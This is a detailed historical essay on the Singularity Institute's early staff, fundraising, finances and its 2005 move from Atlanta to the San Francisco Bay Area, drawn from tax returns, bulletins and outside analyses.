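The Institute apparently had no executive director before 2004, as *Yudkowsky*, the 2005 Wikipedia copy, mentions none. Brian Atkins signed an email as "Director" in 2001, but that most likely meant he sat on the board. The Atkinses are the most likely people to have kept the accounts and filed the tax returns in those years, though no source confirms it.

Fundraising seems to have suffered most. In the autumn of 2002, Yudkowsky's research fellowship, his income from the institute, lost its funding, and he had to look for more himself. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002), he assured supporters that he had savings and that an earlier donor had paid for another four months, starting in November. That money would have lasted until about the end of February 2003, two months before he asked SL4 for a director. Any time he spent looking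 for donors left him less time for research.

Supporters heard from the institute irregularly. It had a news page and posted to mailing lists, but it sent no bulletin until May 2004, so a donor who didn't follow the lists could easily lose touch. Christian Rovner had coordinated the volunteers since September 2002, but no one was in charge of recruiting programmers able to work on a seed AI, so that job fell to Yudkowsky.

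### Tyler Emerson

The institute announced Tyler Emerson as executive director on 4 March 2004, according to the bulletin he sent ten weeks later. The 2005 Wikipedia copy gives 11 March as the date he was hired. The *Timeline* gives "March 4–11" and cites both the bulletin and the institute's news page, so the institute may have published two dates, perhaps because it told the mailing lists first and updated its website a week later. The 4th is the safer date for the announcement because the bulletin gives that day explicitly and was sent soon after the event.

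Little is on record about Emerson before this. The *Timeline* lists "who is Tyler Emerson?" among its gaps still to fill. His known experience was in running a conference. In 2003 he was vice president of the Institute for Accelerating Change, a Los Angeles nonprofit whose president, John Smart, also ran Singularity Watch. The organization changed its name to the Acceleration Studies Foundation in 2005 (*Accelerating Times*, 2005), so later accounts of Emerson's career use that name.

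Emerson and Smart organized the first Accelerating Change Conference, held at Stanford University on 12–14 September 2003. It had twenty-four speakers on subjects from nanotechnology to venture capital, and a regular ticket cost $395. Eight days before it opened, in *The World's First Singularity Conference*, Emerson (2003) offered SL4 readers $50 off. He was already promoting the subject to the institute's supporters six months before it hired him.

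The speakers included Ray Kurzweil, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, who all joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board before the end of 2004. Ben Goertzel, who became its director of research in 2007, also spoke. Emerson may have recruited some of them through the conference, but this is only a guess, since Yudkowsky had known Goertzel since at least 2001 and moved in the same circles as the others.

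According to the bulletin, Emerson was responsible for "guiding the Institute". He would concentrate on management, marketing, planning and "relationship fundraising", which means keeping in touch with donors over the years instead of just asking them for money. He was also supposed to build a larger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI. The job included no research and was close to the one that Yudkowsky had described in the Plan and hoped to give to someone else.

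Emerson probably worked remotely at first. The bulletin listed his phone number with a southwestern Missouri area code, while the institute's had an Atlanta one. He may have kept an old mobile number, but remote work would have been normal for an organization that met its volunteers in a chat room.

### His first year

The bulletin itself, *The SIAI Voice*, was one of the first changes. The institute planned to email it every other month. The first issue covered fundraising, the AI project, the website, volunteers and coming events, and the institute used it to ask readers what they wanted in later issues. It is unclear how many issues followed. In December 2004 the institute started another newsletter, the quarterly *Singularity Update*, so the original schedule was probably too ambitious.

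Emerson also put fundraising on a timetable. In May 2004 the institute was looking for major donors for a challenge grant, in which those donors match other people's gifts up to a set sum. It planned to secure $10,000 in pledges and then run the drive for 90 days, with all the money going towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The drive ran from July to October and raised $35,000, according to the 2005 Wikipedia copy. Eighteen months earlier, Yudkowsky had been writing to supporters about his own finances. Emerson, as manager, now did this for him, and the deadline gave people a reason to give at once.

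The institute also updated its website's page about its board and staff, added a feedback form, and let donors give monthly or yearly. It asked supporters to tell their friends about its work. These were ordinary steps, and an energetic volunteer could have done most of the work, but nobody had been responsible for it. The institute also sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's TransVision conference in Toronto that August.

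The institute then tried to meet the second need in Yudkowsky's post. It announced in the bulletin that finding developers was a top priority, that it had "two confirmed team members, including Eliezer Yudkowsky", and that suitable candidates might be able to start at once, part-time or full-time. The other member may have been Michael Wilson, whom the institute introduced as a researcher two weeks later. In June it released *Becoming a Seed AI Programmer*, a sort of job description for the team. A draft was already on the SL4 wiki under the title "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer".

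Emerson could advertise the jobs better than anyone had before, but the institute was asking people to commit to a project with no starting date, because it still would not start building the AI without proof of a good outcome and Yudkowsky had not finished the theory. By November 2005 it still had no development team at work and was only "tentatively planning" to write the AI in C++ or Java.

### Anissimov and Wilson

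On 7 April 2004, five weeks after announcing Emerson's appointment, the institute named Michael Anissimov advocacy director. Anissimov had volunteered for two years. He was to represent the institute at conferences, approach other groups and individuals, and write about its mission for a wider audience.

This role was part-time, and it is unclear whether it was paid. The institute thanked him among its volunteers in the May bulletin, which suggests he was unpaid through at least April. He became a full-time employee in August 2005, after moving to California.

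Anissimov's role after that is less clear. According to the *Timeline*, the institute hired him as media director in early 2009, which suggests that he had not been on the staff continuously, though he may only have changed titles. In a February 2008 email to supporters, the institute linked to transcripts of talks on his website, Accelerating Future, but did not mention him among its staff. *michael anissimov guest blogging in* (2009), a blog post introducing him as a guest writer, credited him with over 1,600 short articles for WiseGeek, a website that answered general questions. He was also raising money for the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. This much outside work makes it seem unlikely, though still possible, that he worked full-time at the institute without interruption.

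On 1 June 2004, Michael Wilson became an associate researcher, the institute's second official researcher after Yudkowsky. The Wikipedia copy from November 2005 still lists him in that role, but no source records what he worked on, whether the institute paid him or when he stopped.

### The staff of 2007 and 2008

In September 2007 Ben Goertzel, formerly of Webmind, became director of research, although Yudkowsky had been the institute's main researcher since its founding.

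Goertzel's title was misleading. The *February 2008 Update* (Emerson, 2008) describes him as the head of OpenCog, an open-source AI project that the institute sponsored, and chief executive of two companies, Novamente and Biomind. Yudkowsky was meanwhile publishing essays frequently on Overcoming Bias, a blog started by Robin Hanson, and there is no sign that Goertzel directed this work. People on the institute's side later maintained that Goertzel had never drawn a salary from it, and one blamed Emerson for the title. They were writing after the two sides had fallen out over whether Goertzel's approach to AI was safe, so they had a reason to play down his role. Their claim about his salary is still plausible, since he was running two companies.

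OpenCog brought in other people. David Hart, the chief executive of Atlantis Blue, was the institute's director of open source projects. Joel Pitt, an AI engineer and doctoral student, and Gustavo Gama, a systems programmer, joined to help write the first release. The institute finally had programmers working on AI, but they were building on Goertzel's ideas and were not the team Yudkowsky had wanted for his own seed AI.

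Bruce Klein was probably also on the staff. Under "Leadership News" in the same email, Emerson reported that he and Klein had joined the board of the World Transhumanist Association. But that section also covers Kurzweil, Peter Thiel and other outside supporters, and Emerson did not give Klein a title, so the email doesn't confirm that Klein was on the staff.

The people with known posts are as follows.

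| Name | Role | Dates | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow | From 2000; full-time by April 2001 | Yes, through research grants from 2002 to 2005 |
| Christian Rovner | Volunteer coordinator | From September 2002; still active in May 2004 | Probably not |
| Tyler Emerson | Executive director | March 2004 to early 2009 | Yes |
| Michael Anissimov | Advocacy director, later media director | Part-time from April 2004; full-time from August 2005; media director from early 2009 | Unclear at first; yes from August 2005, with a possible gap before 2009 |
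| Michael Wilson | Associate researcher | From June 2004; still listed in November 2005 | Unknown |
| Ben Goertzel | Director of research | From September 2007; involved until 2010 | No salary, according to the institute's side |
| David Hart | Director of open source projects | In post by February 2008 | Unknown |
| Joel Pitt | AI engineer, OpenCog | Joined by February 2008 | Unknown |
| Gustavo Gama | Systems programmer, OpenCog | Joined by February 2008 | Unknown |
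| Michael Vassar | President | From early 2009 | Probably |

The institute was smaller than the table makes it look. Only Yudkowsky, Emerson and Anissimov were certainly full-time paid staff at any point before 2009, and the three may not have been on the payroll together for long.

### A professional advocacy group?

In April 2006, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the longevity research advocacy blog Fight Aging!, praised the institute for having turned from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group since Emerson took over. The blogger considered Thiel's arrival as adviser and patron the high point of this change, and advised other activists to watch how the institute did things.

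Emerson wrote in with two corrections. He said the Singularity Summit, a conference planned for the following month, was a Stanford event that the institute was only co-sponsoring. He also did not want sole credit for winning Thiel's support, because Thiel had become involved partly out of admiration for the institute's aims and especially Yudkowsky's work. The second correction weakens the blogger's contrast. Two years after hiring a manager, the institute had won its most important supporter partly through Yudkowsky's writing and research, as it had many of its earlier supporters.

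In the comments below the post, a reader called Kip asked why the institute was so keen to bring about something it considered dangerous. Emerson replied that the institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was viable, and would build one only if the research showed that it was. Kip then quoted the stated purpose on the institute's website, "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", which included no such condition. Emerson accepted that the page had given Kip the wrong impression. He explained that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and that he hoped to revise it after the Summit and some new hires if that was the best use of their time.

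This was a lapse for an advocacy group. For two years, the institute had drawn new people to a website that contradicted its executive director on whether the institute wanted to hurry. Emerson may have been right that other work mattered more, but the public could hardly have known which version to believe.

The blogger was right about the institute's management. By the spring of 2006 it had a full-time manager, regular newsletters, fundraising drives with deadlines and a board of well-known advisers, none of which it had in 2003. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) lists its tax returns as the short Form 990-EZ for 2002 to 2004 and the full Form 990 for 2005 to 2007. The change is consistent with growth, although a small charity may also choose to file the full form.

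Financial controls may have been weaker. In November 2009, Amy Willey Labenz, an intern, discovered that a former contractor had embezzled from the institute. The *Timeline* puts the theft at $118,803 but gives no start date, so it may have begun only after Emerson left.

In 2006 the institute's stated purpose was still to create a Friendly AI, and it wanted publicity mainly to pay for research and attract researchers, so "advocacy group" is the less accurate half of the description. Emerson complained in the discussion about the lack of money and of exceptional people studying the problem. He had made the institute much better at asking for both, but its research depended on Yudkowsky about as much as before.

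### The handover to Michael Vassar

Emerson stepped down in early 2009, after almost five years. His reasons are not on record. On 16 February, Michael Vassar introduced himself as the new president in *Introducing Myself* (MIRI, 2009), a post on the institute's blog. He had been taking over management over the previous few weeks, and asked volunteers, donors and aspiring researchers to contact him instead of Emerson.

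Vassar had founded SirGroovy.com, a company that licensed music online, and left it to take the post. He had supported the institute since its founding and played a major part in arranging the matching funds for its 2007 challenge grant. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* gives the sum he raised as $200,000. The institute had again chosen someone it already knew who could raise money. Unlike Emerson, he had also published on technological risk, including an analysis of the dangers of molecular manufacturing with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas.

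Vassar took the title of president, and the institute does not seem to have had another executive director until Luke Muehlhauser in November 2011. In the same post, Vassar promised to build on successes such as the Summit. He also wanted the institute to produce more research, using both its own staff and outside researchers.

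## Where the money came from and what it paid for

The institute took in less than $100,000 in 2004 and at least $323,000 in 2007. Much of the increase came from a few rich people, above all Peter Thiel, a co-founder and former chief executive of PayPal. Their money let the institute pay better salaries and put on a large conference, but its budget then depended on whether the same people gave again.

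### The yearly accounts

Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* is the closest thing to a history of the accounts. Reinhart, who had no connection with the institute and had never given it money, went through its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 to decide whether to donate. He graphed the yearly totals but gave only some of the figures in his text. He had no data for 2000 and 2001, though MIRI now lists those returns on its website. The table combines the sums he states with limits inferred from other evidence.

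| Year | Income | Spending | Result and year-end balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Under $100,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2001 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2002 | Under $100,000 | Included a grant to Yudkowsky | Surplus |
| 2003 | Under $100,000 | Included a grant to Yudkowsky | Surplus |
| 2004 | Between about $44,000 and $100,000 | Included a grant to Yudkowsky | Surplus; $32,450 |
| 2005 | More than $130,000 | At least about $72,000 | Surplus; probably $95,105 |
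| 2006 | Included part of a $200,000 drive | Unknown | Surplus |
| 2007 | At least $323,000 | Included $101,577 for the Singularity Summit | Surplus |
| 2008 | Unknown | More than income | Deficit |

The upper limits come from the form the institute filed. In those years a charity could use the short Form 990-EZ only if it took in less than $100,000 and held less than $250,000 in assets. The institute used it for 2000 and for 2002 to 2004, then switched to the full form for 2005. The IRS raised the income limit to $1 million for 2008, so the institute's return to the short form that year doesn't mean its income had fallen below $100,000.

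The lower limit for 2004 is the total of the March and April gifts plus the proceeds of that year's fundraising drive. The lower limit for 2005 is the institute's reported spending on programs plus the increase in its funds on hand over the year.

Reinhart found two mistakes in the balances. In the first, which is trivial, the institute gave its balance at the end of 2004 as $32,445.76, although its own figures add up to $32,450.41, the balance it used at the start of 2005. Reinhart puts the difference at $4.86, but it is $4.65.

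The second mistake is much larger. By Reinhart's calculation, the institute should have started 2006 with $165,284, but it reported $95,105, a difference of $70,179. He noticed that this was close to the $72,000 the institute had estimated for its 2005 program spending, and concluded that it had left out most of this spending when calculating that year's balance. He was satisfied that no money was missing, because the later returns showed the balances he expected.

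His explanation is plausible, though the two sums differ by $1,821 and he does not explain the difference. If he is right, the institute's bank balance grew by about $63,000 in 2005, from about $32,000 a year earlier. Without the correction, it would seem to have grown by $133,000.

### The founders and nine other donors

No source gives a figure for the founders' own contributions. Yudkowsky was already working full-time in April 2001, when the institute announced that gifts to it were tax-deductible, so its first money can hardly have come from the public. Brian Atkins is the most likely source. That month Yudkowsky (2001) invited readers of the Foresight Institute's website to give by check, credit card or PayPal. PayPal was Thiel's company, and he led a fundraising drive for the institute more than four years later.

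By the autumn of 2002, whatever the founders were giving no longer covered Yudkowsky's fellowship, and he had to look for other donors. The best record of the donors he and the Singularity Institute found is the list of gifts for March and April 2004 in the institute's bulletin.

| Donor | Type of gift | Total over two months |
|---|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | Single gift | $7,000 |
| Mikko Rauhala | Single gift | $1,200 |
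| Jason Joachim | $150 a month | $300 |
| David Hansen | $100 a month | $200 |
| Michael Wilson | Single gift | $200 |
| Anonymous | Single gift | $200 |
| Three others | $10 a month each | $60 |
| **Total** | | **$9,160** |

The total assumes that the monthly donors paid in both months. Of the nine donors, Evans alone gave 76 percent of it, and Evans and Rauhala together gave 90 percent. Yudkowsky had already expected little from small gifts when he wrote the Plan.

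The only income the institute could count on was the monthly gifts, which totaled $280 a month, or $3,360 a year. More than half of that came from Joachim. This might have covered a website and some printing, but it was far too little to employ anyone. Emerson, the newly appointed executive director, needed to raise enough to pay both himself and Yudkowsky.

Neither of the Atkinses is on the list. One of them could be the anonymous donor, or they might have paid bills directly or given at other times of the year. But their absence suggests that, two years after the trouble with the fellowship began, the institute could no longer rely on its founders for regular support.

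The list also shows why a tiny charity had good reason to thank people by name and keep in touch with them. Evans, who later co-founded Linc Global, kept supporting the institute. He and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, matched gifts up to $125,000 in a drive that began in December 2010. He is now one of the ten donors MIRI names as having given at least $500,000 each.

### Two matching drives

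Emerson's first drive, the 2004 challenge grant for Yudkowsky's salary, depended on the same sort of people. Joachim made the first pledge, $2,000 of the $10,000 in matching money. If other supporters gave another $10,000, the drive would raise $20,000.

The drive did better than that, raising $35,000 according to a 2011 copy of the Wikipedia article *Singularity Institute*. Perhaps the larger donors increased their pledges, or people kept giving after the match ran out. It is unclear whether the $35,000 includes the matching money. The sum is believable, since it fits within the income limit for 2004. Even if all of it went to Yudkowsky, it was a modest wage for a year's research.

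Thiel's first drive was much larger. He offered to match gifts up to $100,000, and the institute ran the challenge from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The dates suited American donors, who had eleven days left to make a gift they could deduct from their 2005 taxes and could still give, or give again, in the new year.

*Singularity Institute* records that the challenge reached its target, which brought the total to $200,000 with Thiel's match. *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on the longevity website Live Forever Club, dates his contribution to February 2006, perhaps because he paid when the drive ended. Reinhart got his figure for Thiel's 2006 gift by talking to the institute, so it is less reliable than the sums he took from the returns.

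Thiel's offer to match donations may have mattered as much as his money. Other supporters had to give $100,000 in about two months, eleven times what the nine donors gave in March and April 2004. The offer gave them a deadline and showed them that a successful investor took the institute seriously, though Thiel might have given the same amount anyway. Without a list of donors, there is no way to tell whether the $100,000 came from hundreds of new supporters or from a few more people like Evans.

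### Three gifts in 2007

The institute tried to raise far more the next year. On 10 May 2007 Emerson sent a notice to the popular weblog Boing Boing (*Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"*, 2007) announcing a $400,000 matching challenge backed by Thiel. He said it would pay for a long-term research program. The institute's announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, described the purpose more broadly, as expanding its "research, education, and outreach initiatives" that year. The same post mentions that Ray Kurzweil had recently been appointed to the board of directors, so he must have joined around the spring of 2007.

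Thiel was supposed to provide half of the $400,000 in matching funds, according to Live Forever Club. Michael Vassar, the future president, is credited with raising $200,000, which would account for the other half. The gifts that Reinhart found for 2007 only partly fit this arrangement:

| Donor | Gift in 2007 | Share of the three gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | $125,000 | 39% |
| Robert F. Zahra Jr. | $123,000 | 38% |
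| Brian Cartmell | $75,000 | 23% |
| **Total** | **$323,000** | **100%** |

Zahra and Cartmell together gave $198,000, which may be the money Vassar raised, though no source connects their gifts to him. Thiel's $125,000 is well short of $200,000. He may have paid the rest in 2008, or he may have owed less because other donors didn't give enough to draw the full match.

There is some evidence that other supporters didn't match the three gifts dollar for dollar. Reinhart writes that these gifts made up most of the public's support for the institute in 2007. If "most" means more than half, the institute received less than $646,000 in donations that year, and the other supporters together gave less than the three donors did. The drive probably fell short of its $400,000 target, unless much of the money arrived in 2008.

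By the same reasoning, the three donors must have given between 50 and 100 percent of the year's donations. Their share was 81 percent if the institute raised $400,000 in all, and 65 percent if it raised $500,000. Thiel, the institute's best-known donor, gave at most 39 percent of the 2007 total, and Zahra gave almost as much as he did.

Besides donations, the institute earned some interest and a little commission from Amazon. Reinhart writes that it first earned income from the Summit in 2007, but also that the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the 2007 income came from something other than tickets and sponsorship. The Summit cost the institute $101,577 in 2007, almost a third of the total of the three large gifts from Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell, so whatever it earned that year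 mattered much less than those gifts.

### How Yudkowsky was paid

In its first years, the institute's main expense was probably Yudkowsky's pay. It paid him through research grants from 2002 to 2005, though Reinhart lists them only up to 2004 in one passage. From 2006 it reported his pay as a salary.

An employer withholds tax from a salary and pays its own share of the payroll taxes, while the recipient of a grant has to sort out his own tax. Grants suited the Institute when it had one researcher and unsteady income, because it could award one whenever it had the money. Once it had a manager and larger donors, a regular salary was more normal and easier for outsiders to understand.

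The institute stated in its returns that, because Yudkowsky was an officer, no public funds went into his grants. It presumably said this because a charity's grant to one of its own officers can look as if insiders are using its money for themselves. Insiders may well have paid for the earliest grants, which is what the statement would imply if "public funds" meant gifts from the public.

That reading doesn't fit the evidence from 2004. In May the institute asked the public to contribute to Yudkowsky's pay and promised that all the money would go to him. If it kept its promise, gifts from the public paid for at least part of his grant. The institute may have meant government money, but then his position as an officer is an odd reason to give. More likely, it wrote the sentence when insiders did cover his grants and repeated it after that was no longer true. The full returns might settle the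 matter, since a charity has to describe its grants in them.

Yudkowsky's salary for 2007 and 2008 has to be estimated from his 2009 pay, which the institute reported as $95,000. He told Reinhart that this figure included his first month's pay for 2010 because of a payroll company's mistake. If it covered thirteen months, he was earning about $88,000 a year. He believed that his salary had stayed roughly the same from 2008 to 2010. Reinhart found that it had risen by 20 percent in 2008, so it would have been about $73,000 in 2007.

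These estimates can't be far off. Yudkowsky's salary is listed as $80,000 in notes of a February 2011 conversation between the institute and the charity evaluator GiveWell, hosted by Open Philanthropy (2011). Three years after raising money for a subsistence wage, the institute was paying him about twice what the entire 2004 drive had brought in. Reinhart considered this reasonable, since Yudkowsky could have earned much more as a programmer in private industry. A reader from Connecticut added that friends who had moved to San Francisco advised against taking a job there for less than $90,000.

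Total officer pay jumped in 2006, as donations did. Part of the jump may only reflect the change from grants to salaries, if Reinhart counted the earlier grants as a separate expense. Total officer pay then fell each year, even in 2008, when Yudkowsky got his raise, so the institute must have paid the other officers less in total, either because there were fewer of them or because they earned less. The returns should also list Emerson's pay, but Reinhart does not give the figure in his text.

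### The deficit of 2008

The institute ran a surplus every year from 2002 to 2007, but in 2008 it spent more than it took in. Reinhart thought it was using up money left over from 2007, which is the most likely explanation. Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell had given money for an expansion, and a charity that receives a large gift one year and spends it the next will run a surplus and then a deficit, even if everything goes to plan.

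The timing suggests the expansion was slower than Emerson had hoped. The institute had asked for the money to fund its growth in 2007, but much of it was evidently still unspent at the end of that year. In 2008 it held a third Summit, started a summer intern program, supported the OpenCog software project and raised Yudkowsky's salary, any of which could have contributed to the deficit. Donations may also have fallen during the financial crisis that autumn, but Reinhart describes public support as growing steadily, so extra spending is the better guess.

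A deficit of this kind is harmless as long as new gifts arrive before the old ones run out, but the institute had little in reserve. Reinhart calculated that the assets on its latest return, for 2009, would have covered less than a year of its spending, partly because it had reported a theft of $118,803 that year, almost as much as Thiel gave in 2007.

### What large donors made possible

Reinhart had expected the institute to be funded by small gifts from enthusiasts, and was surprised by how much it relied on a few people. He urged it to broaden its donor base and build up a year's reserves. The advice was sensible for 2011 but would have been hard to follow in 2004. At the 2004 rate, the institute's regular monthly gifts would have taken 37 years to add up to what Thiel gave in 2007. It had no foundation grants, and few people would have supported its stated purpose of building a self-improving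 AI.

Large gifts also suited Yudkowsky, who had hoped for a single very wealthy donor since the Plan. Thiel came closest to being that donor. No one has reported that he put conditions on his gifts or tried to direct the research.

But the money did not pay for the staff the Plan had promised. Yudkowsky had expected an institute with between $100,000 and $1 million to employ at least two full-time developers, including himself. By 2007 the institute was well within that range, and he was still its only full-time researcher. A larger share of the new money seems to have gone to management and publicity. That may have been a sound investment if the publicity later brought in researchers and donors, but someone who gave in May 2007 because of Emerson's notice about a research program might have expected more research.

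Relying on a few people also put the institute's status as a public charity at risk. To keep that status, a charity normally has to get at least a third of its support over several years from the public, and one person's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of total support. Most of Thiel's $125,000 would therefore not have counted, though the same sum from a thousand people would have counted in full. This gave the institute another reason to run matching drives, which used a large donor's money to attract small gifts. The institute kept its status, so it must have had enough other support.

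The institute still depended on Thiel after Emerson left. It told GiveWell in February 2011 that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had received over the past year. His share, between 36 and 50 percent, was probably no smaller than in 2007, although the institute had become much better known. Without his money, it would have had to cut staff or programs within months.

By 2011, three of the institute's five board members were major recent donors, according to a comment under Reinhart's analysis. The other two were Yudkowsky and Vassar. In the Plan, eleven years earlier, Yudkowsky had warned that a board of funders might lose their nerve when the AI was ready to run. The institute had not yet begun to build the AI in 2011.

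## The move to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005

In the Plan, Yudkowsky had reserved Silicon Valley offices for the last stage of the institute's growth, when it would have $100 million or more. The institute moved there in February 2005, after ending 2004 with $32,450 in the bank. There is no known record of it opening an office. Its executive director and its main researcher moved to two neighboring cities south of San Francisco Bay, and the advocacy director joined them that summer.

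### How little there was in Atlanta

Two of the institute's three founders had only just arrived in Atlanta when they incorporated it there. Yudkowsky had come from Chicago by late June 2000, and Sabine Atkins came from Germany in July. The founders left no explanation of why they chose the city. It was probably because Brian Atkins lived there, since in 2001 he was offering helpful readers a free lunch in Atlanta.

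The institute formed few local ties in the next four years. Emerson probably worked from elsewhere and the volunteers met in a chat room, so little else had to move when Yudkowsky did.

### Who moved, and when

The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the move to 2 February 2005 and cites the institute's news page. The details about each person come from *Yudkowsky*, a Wikipedia copy from November 2005.

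| Person | Before | After | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler Emerson | Unknown; he had a Missouri phone number in May 2004 | Sunnyvale | February 2005, or possibly earlier |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Atlanta | Santa Clara | February 2005 |
| Michael Anissimov | Unknown; possibly elsewhere in the Bay Area | Santa Clara | August 2005 |
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Atlanta | No move on record | None |

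The doubts in the table come from the wording of the institute's announcement, which Alignment Forum's wiki article *The SF Bay Area* quotes from a copy of the news page archived in February 2006. The institute wrote that Emerson and Anissimov were "both located in the Bay Area", along with Yudkowsky "(since February)". On a strict reading, "since February" applies only to Yudkowsky, and Emerson could have been there already.

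It is unclear where Anissimov lived before he moved to Santa Clara in August. If the announcement dates from early February, he was already in the Bay Area six months before that move, so it must have been a short one within the region. But the phrase "since February" is unlikely in a text written on 2 February. The institute may have updated the text after August, in which case Anissimov could have come from anywhere. Yudkowsky is the only one of the three known to have lived in Atlanta, so "the institute moved from Atlanta" mostly refers to his move.

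### What stayed behind

The institute probably remained a Georgia corporation that did business in California, a common arrangement. Moving its staff did not change its legal home, and there is no sign that it filed the papers needed to become a California corporation. As a Georgia corporation, it would not have been subject to California's limit on employees' board seats, though nobody is known to have considered this in 2005. Its federal tax exemption did not depend on where the staff lived, so donors could still deduct their gifts.

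The staff presumably worked at home, as Yudkowsky had expected a small institute to do. The first shared premises on record were a house, used after Emerson's time. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* reports that in the summer of 2009 fifteen readers of LessWrong, the rationality website Yudkowsky had started that February, gathered "in a big house in Santa Clara" to work on the institute's projects. By the end of 2010 the program was moving to Berkeley and had only temporary arrangements. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, someone hoping to visit in January 2011 asked online whether the house still existed.

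No source records that the Atkinses followed the others to California. Their role seems to have shrunk before the move. Neither is named among the spring 2004 donors, and by then Emerson had taken over management and fundraising. It is unclear how long either stayed on the board. A 2011 comment under Reinhart's *SIAI* mentions a "major turnover" of directors, but not who left or when.

The institute's public contact details moved too. In the press release that Yudkowsky forwarded to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), Emerson's phone number had the same area code as Stanford's.

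### The reasons given, and the ties to Foresight

The institute said the move would help it "stay in better contact with donors" and find team members and collaborators. The 2005 Wikipedia copy adds that dozens of donors and supporters already lived in the area. No list of them has turned up, and it is hard to believe that dozens gave regularly, since the institute had thanked only nine donors in all for March and April 2004. Most must have given occasionally or not at all. But the Plan had depended on a few rich individuals, mostly in Silicon Valley, rather than on many donors.

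The Singularity Institute's oldest connection in the area was the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto. Yudkowsky had hurried to finish a new version of his AI design for a Foresight gathering in May 2000, two months before the Singularity Institute was founded. When Foresight published his news about the tax exemption in April 2001, it introduced him as one of its Senior Associates, the supporters for whom it held these gatherings. That June, the Singularity Institute published guidelines on Friendly AI, a counterpart to Foresight's guidelines for safe nanotechnology.

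Yudkowsky spoke at another Senior Associates gathering in 2003. His talk, "Foundations of Order", presented seed AI as a new way for order to arise. He argued that evolution had built human intelligence, but a seed AI would be intelligence building on intelligence, and that humans belonged to the transition between the two eras. The institute published an edited transcript on its website as "Why We Need Friendly AI". In October 2004, Christine Peterson, Foresight's vice president of policy, became one of the first two members of the institute's advisory board.

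While the institute was still in Georgia, Foresight gave it an audience, a model for its guidelines and an adviser, which required little more than an occasional flight to California. The relationship made Silicon Valley a natural place to go, but it also weakens the case that the institute had to be based there. The relationship continued after the move, and *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* lists Foresight as one of the partners.

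### Did the move work?

The institute's income rose from under $100,000 in 2004 to more than $130,000 in 2005. Some of the increase may have come from Peter Thiel's matching challenge, which began that December. Some would probably have occurred even if the institute had stayed in Atlanta, because Emerson had begun fundraising in 2004 and a second year under a full-time manager could be expected to raise more than the first.

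Thiel's support is the best argument for the move. He was a Bay Area investor, and his challenge, which offered to match $100,000 in gifts to the institute, began ten months after the move. He could have read Yudkowsky's essays from anywhere, but making such an offer takes more trust than admiring someone's essays, and trust is easier to win in person. The move probably helped win his support, though it is unclear how much.

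The results for collaborators are also mixed. Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program and the institute put on the first Singularity Summit together in May 2006, which was surely easier to arrange from Sunnyvale than from Atlanta. However, Emerson had already helped to run a conference at Stanford before he worked for the institute. By 2008 the Summit's partners included DFJ, a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, and the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, which suggests that the institute made new local contacts. It held the 2009 Summit in New York, so it did not need to be based near the Summit to run it.

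Recruitment initially benefited least from the move. Nine months later, the institute still had no team of AI developers at work, though it had been looking for one since 2004. It continued to fill senior posts with people it already knew, such as Anissimov, Ben Goertzel and Michael Vassar.

The move to the Bay Area became useful later, when the institute had a reason to bring strangers together. It started a summer intern program in June 2008 and had the house in Santa Clara a year later. It still found many of its visitors through the internet, and they traveled to California. A house in Atlanta might have been enough for a summer program, but people considering a longer stay would have found fewer other jobs in AI and software there.

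### Somewhere cheaper

There is no record of how much the move cost or who paid for it. The lasting expense was the cost of living, since all the staff now had to live in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. In 2011 Reinhart advised the institute to "consider relocating to a cheaper part of the planet". He reasoned that its researchers would have to work for less than the market rate, or for nothing, so they should live where their money would go further. He also worried about the cost of recruiting more of them.

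Another critic made a similar argument online, suggesting that Yudkowsky could live on less elsewhere. A defender of the location answered that nowhere else had so many potential donors, critics and employees, and guessed that Thiel would never have supported an institute in Atlanta. He compared the institute to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which moved from Florida to San Francisco in about 2007 and was receiving gifts and grants in the millions a year or two later. He had disliked the expense at the time and still thought the foundation wasted much of the money, which makes his claim that the move helped raise it more credible. But Wikipedia was also one of the most popular websites in the world, and the foundation might have received large gifts even if it had stayed in Florida.

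The critic was not persuaded. He pointed out that the institute wrote philosophical essays and ran a yearly conference but did not develop software, and that most of its staff were neither computer professionals nor graduates of local universities. He also argued that Thiel could use the internet or get on a plane. He cited Facebook as an example, believing it had stayed in Massachusetts until 2011. Facebook had actually moved to Palo Alto in 2004, the year Thiel became its first outside investor, so the example supports the case for moving.

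A rough calculation favors staying, at least for such a small institute. Suppose moving to a cheaper city had let it cut Yudkowsky's 2011 salary of $80,000 by a quarter without making him worse off, saving $20,000 a year. Thiel had given $250,000 over the previous year, so leaving would have lost money on average if it raised the chance of losing his support by more than 8 percentage points. With five such salaries, the institute would have saved $100,000, and the break-even point would have been 40 percentage points. The case for Reinhart's advice therefore gets stronger as the staff grows, provided the donors don't object to the move.

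MIRI reconsidered its location in 2020 and 2021. It considered moving from Berkeley to somewhere such as New Hampshire or Toronto, but decided in July 2021 to stay.

### The supposed change of mission

The institute moved to Silicon Valley and changed its mission at different times. Short histories often combine the two events. In these accounts, the institute set out to speed up AI, grew worried about the dangers, and moved in 2005 to work on them instead.

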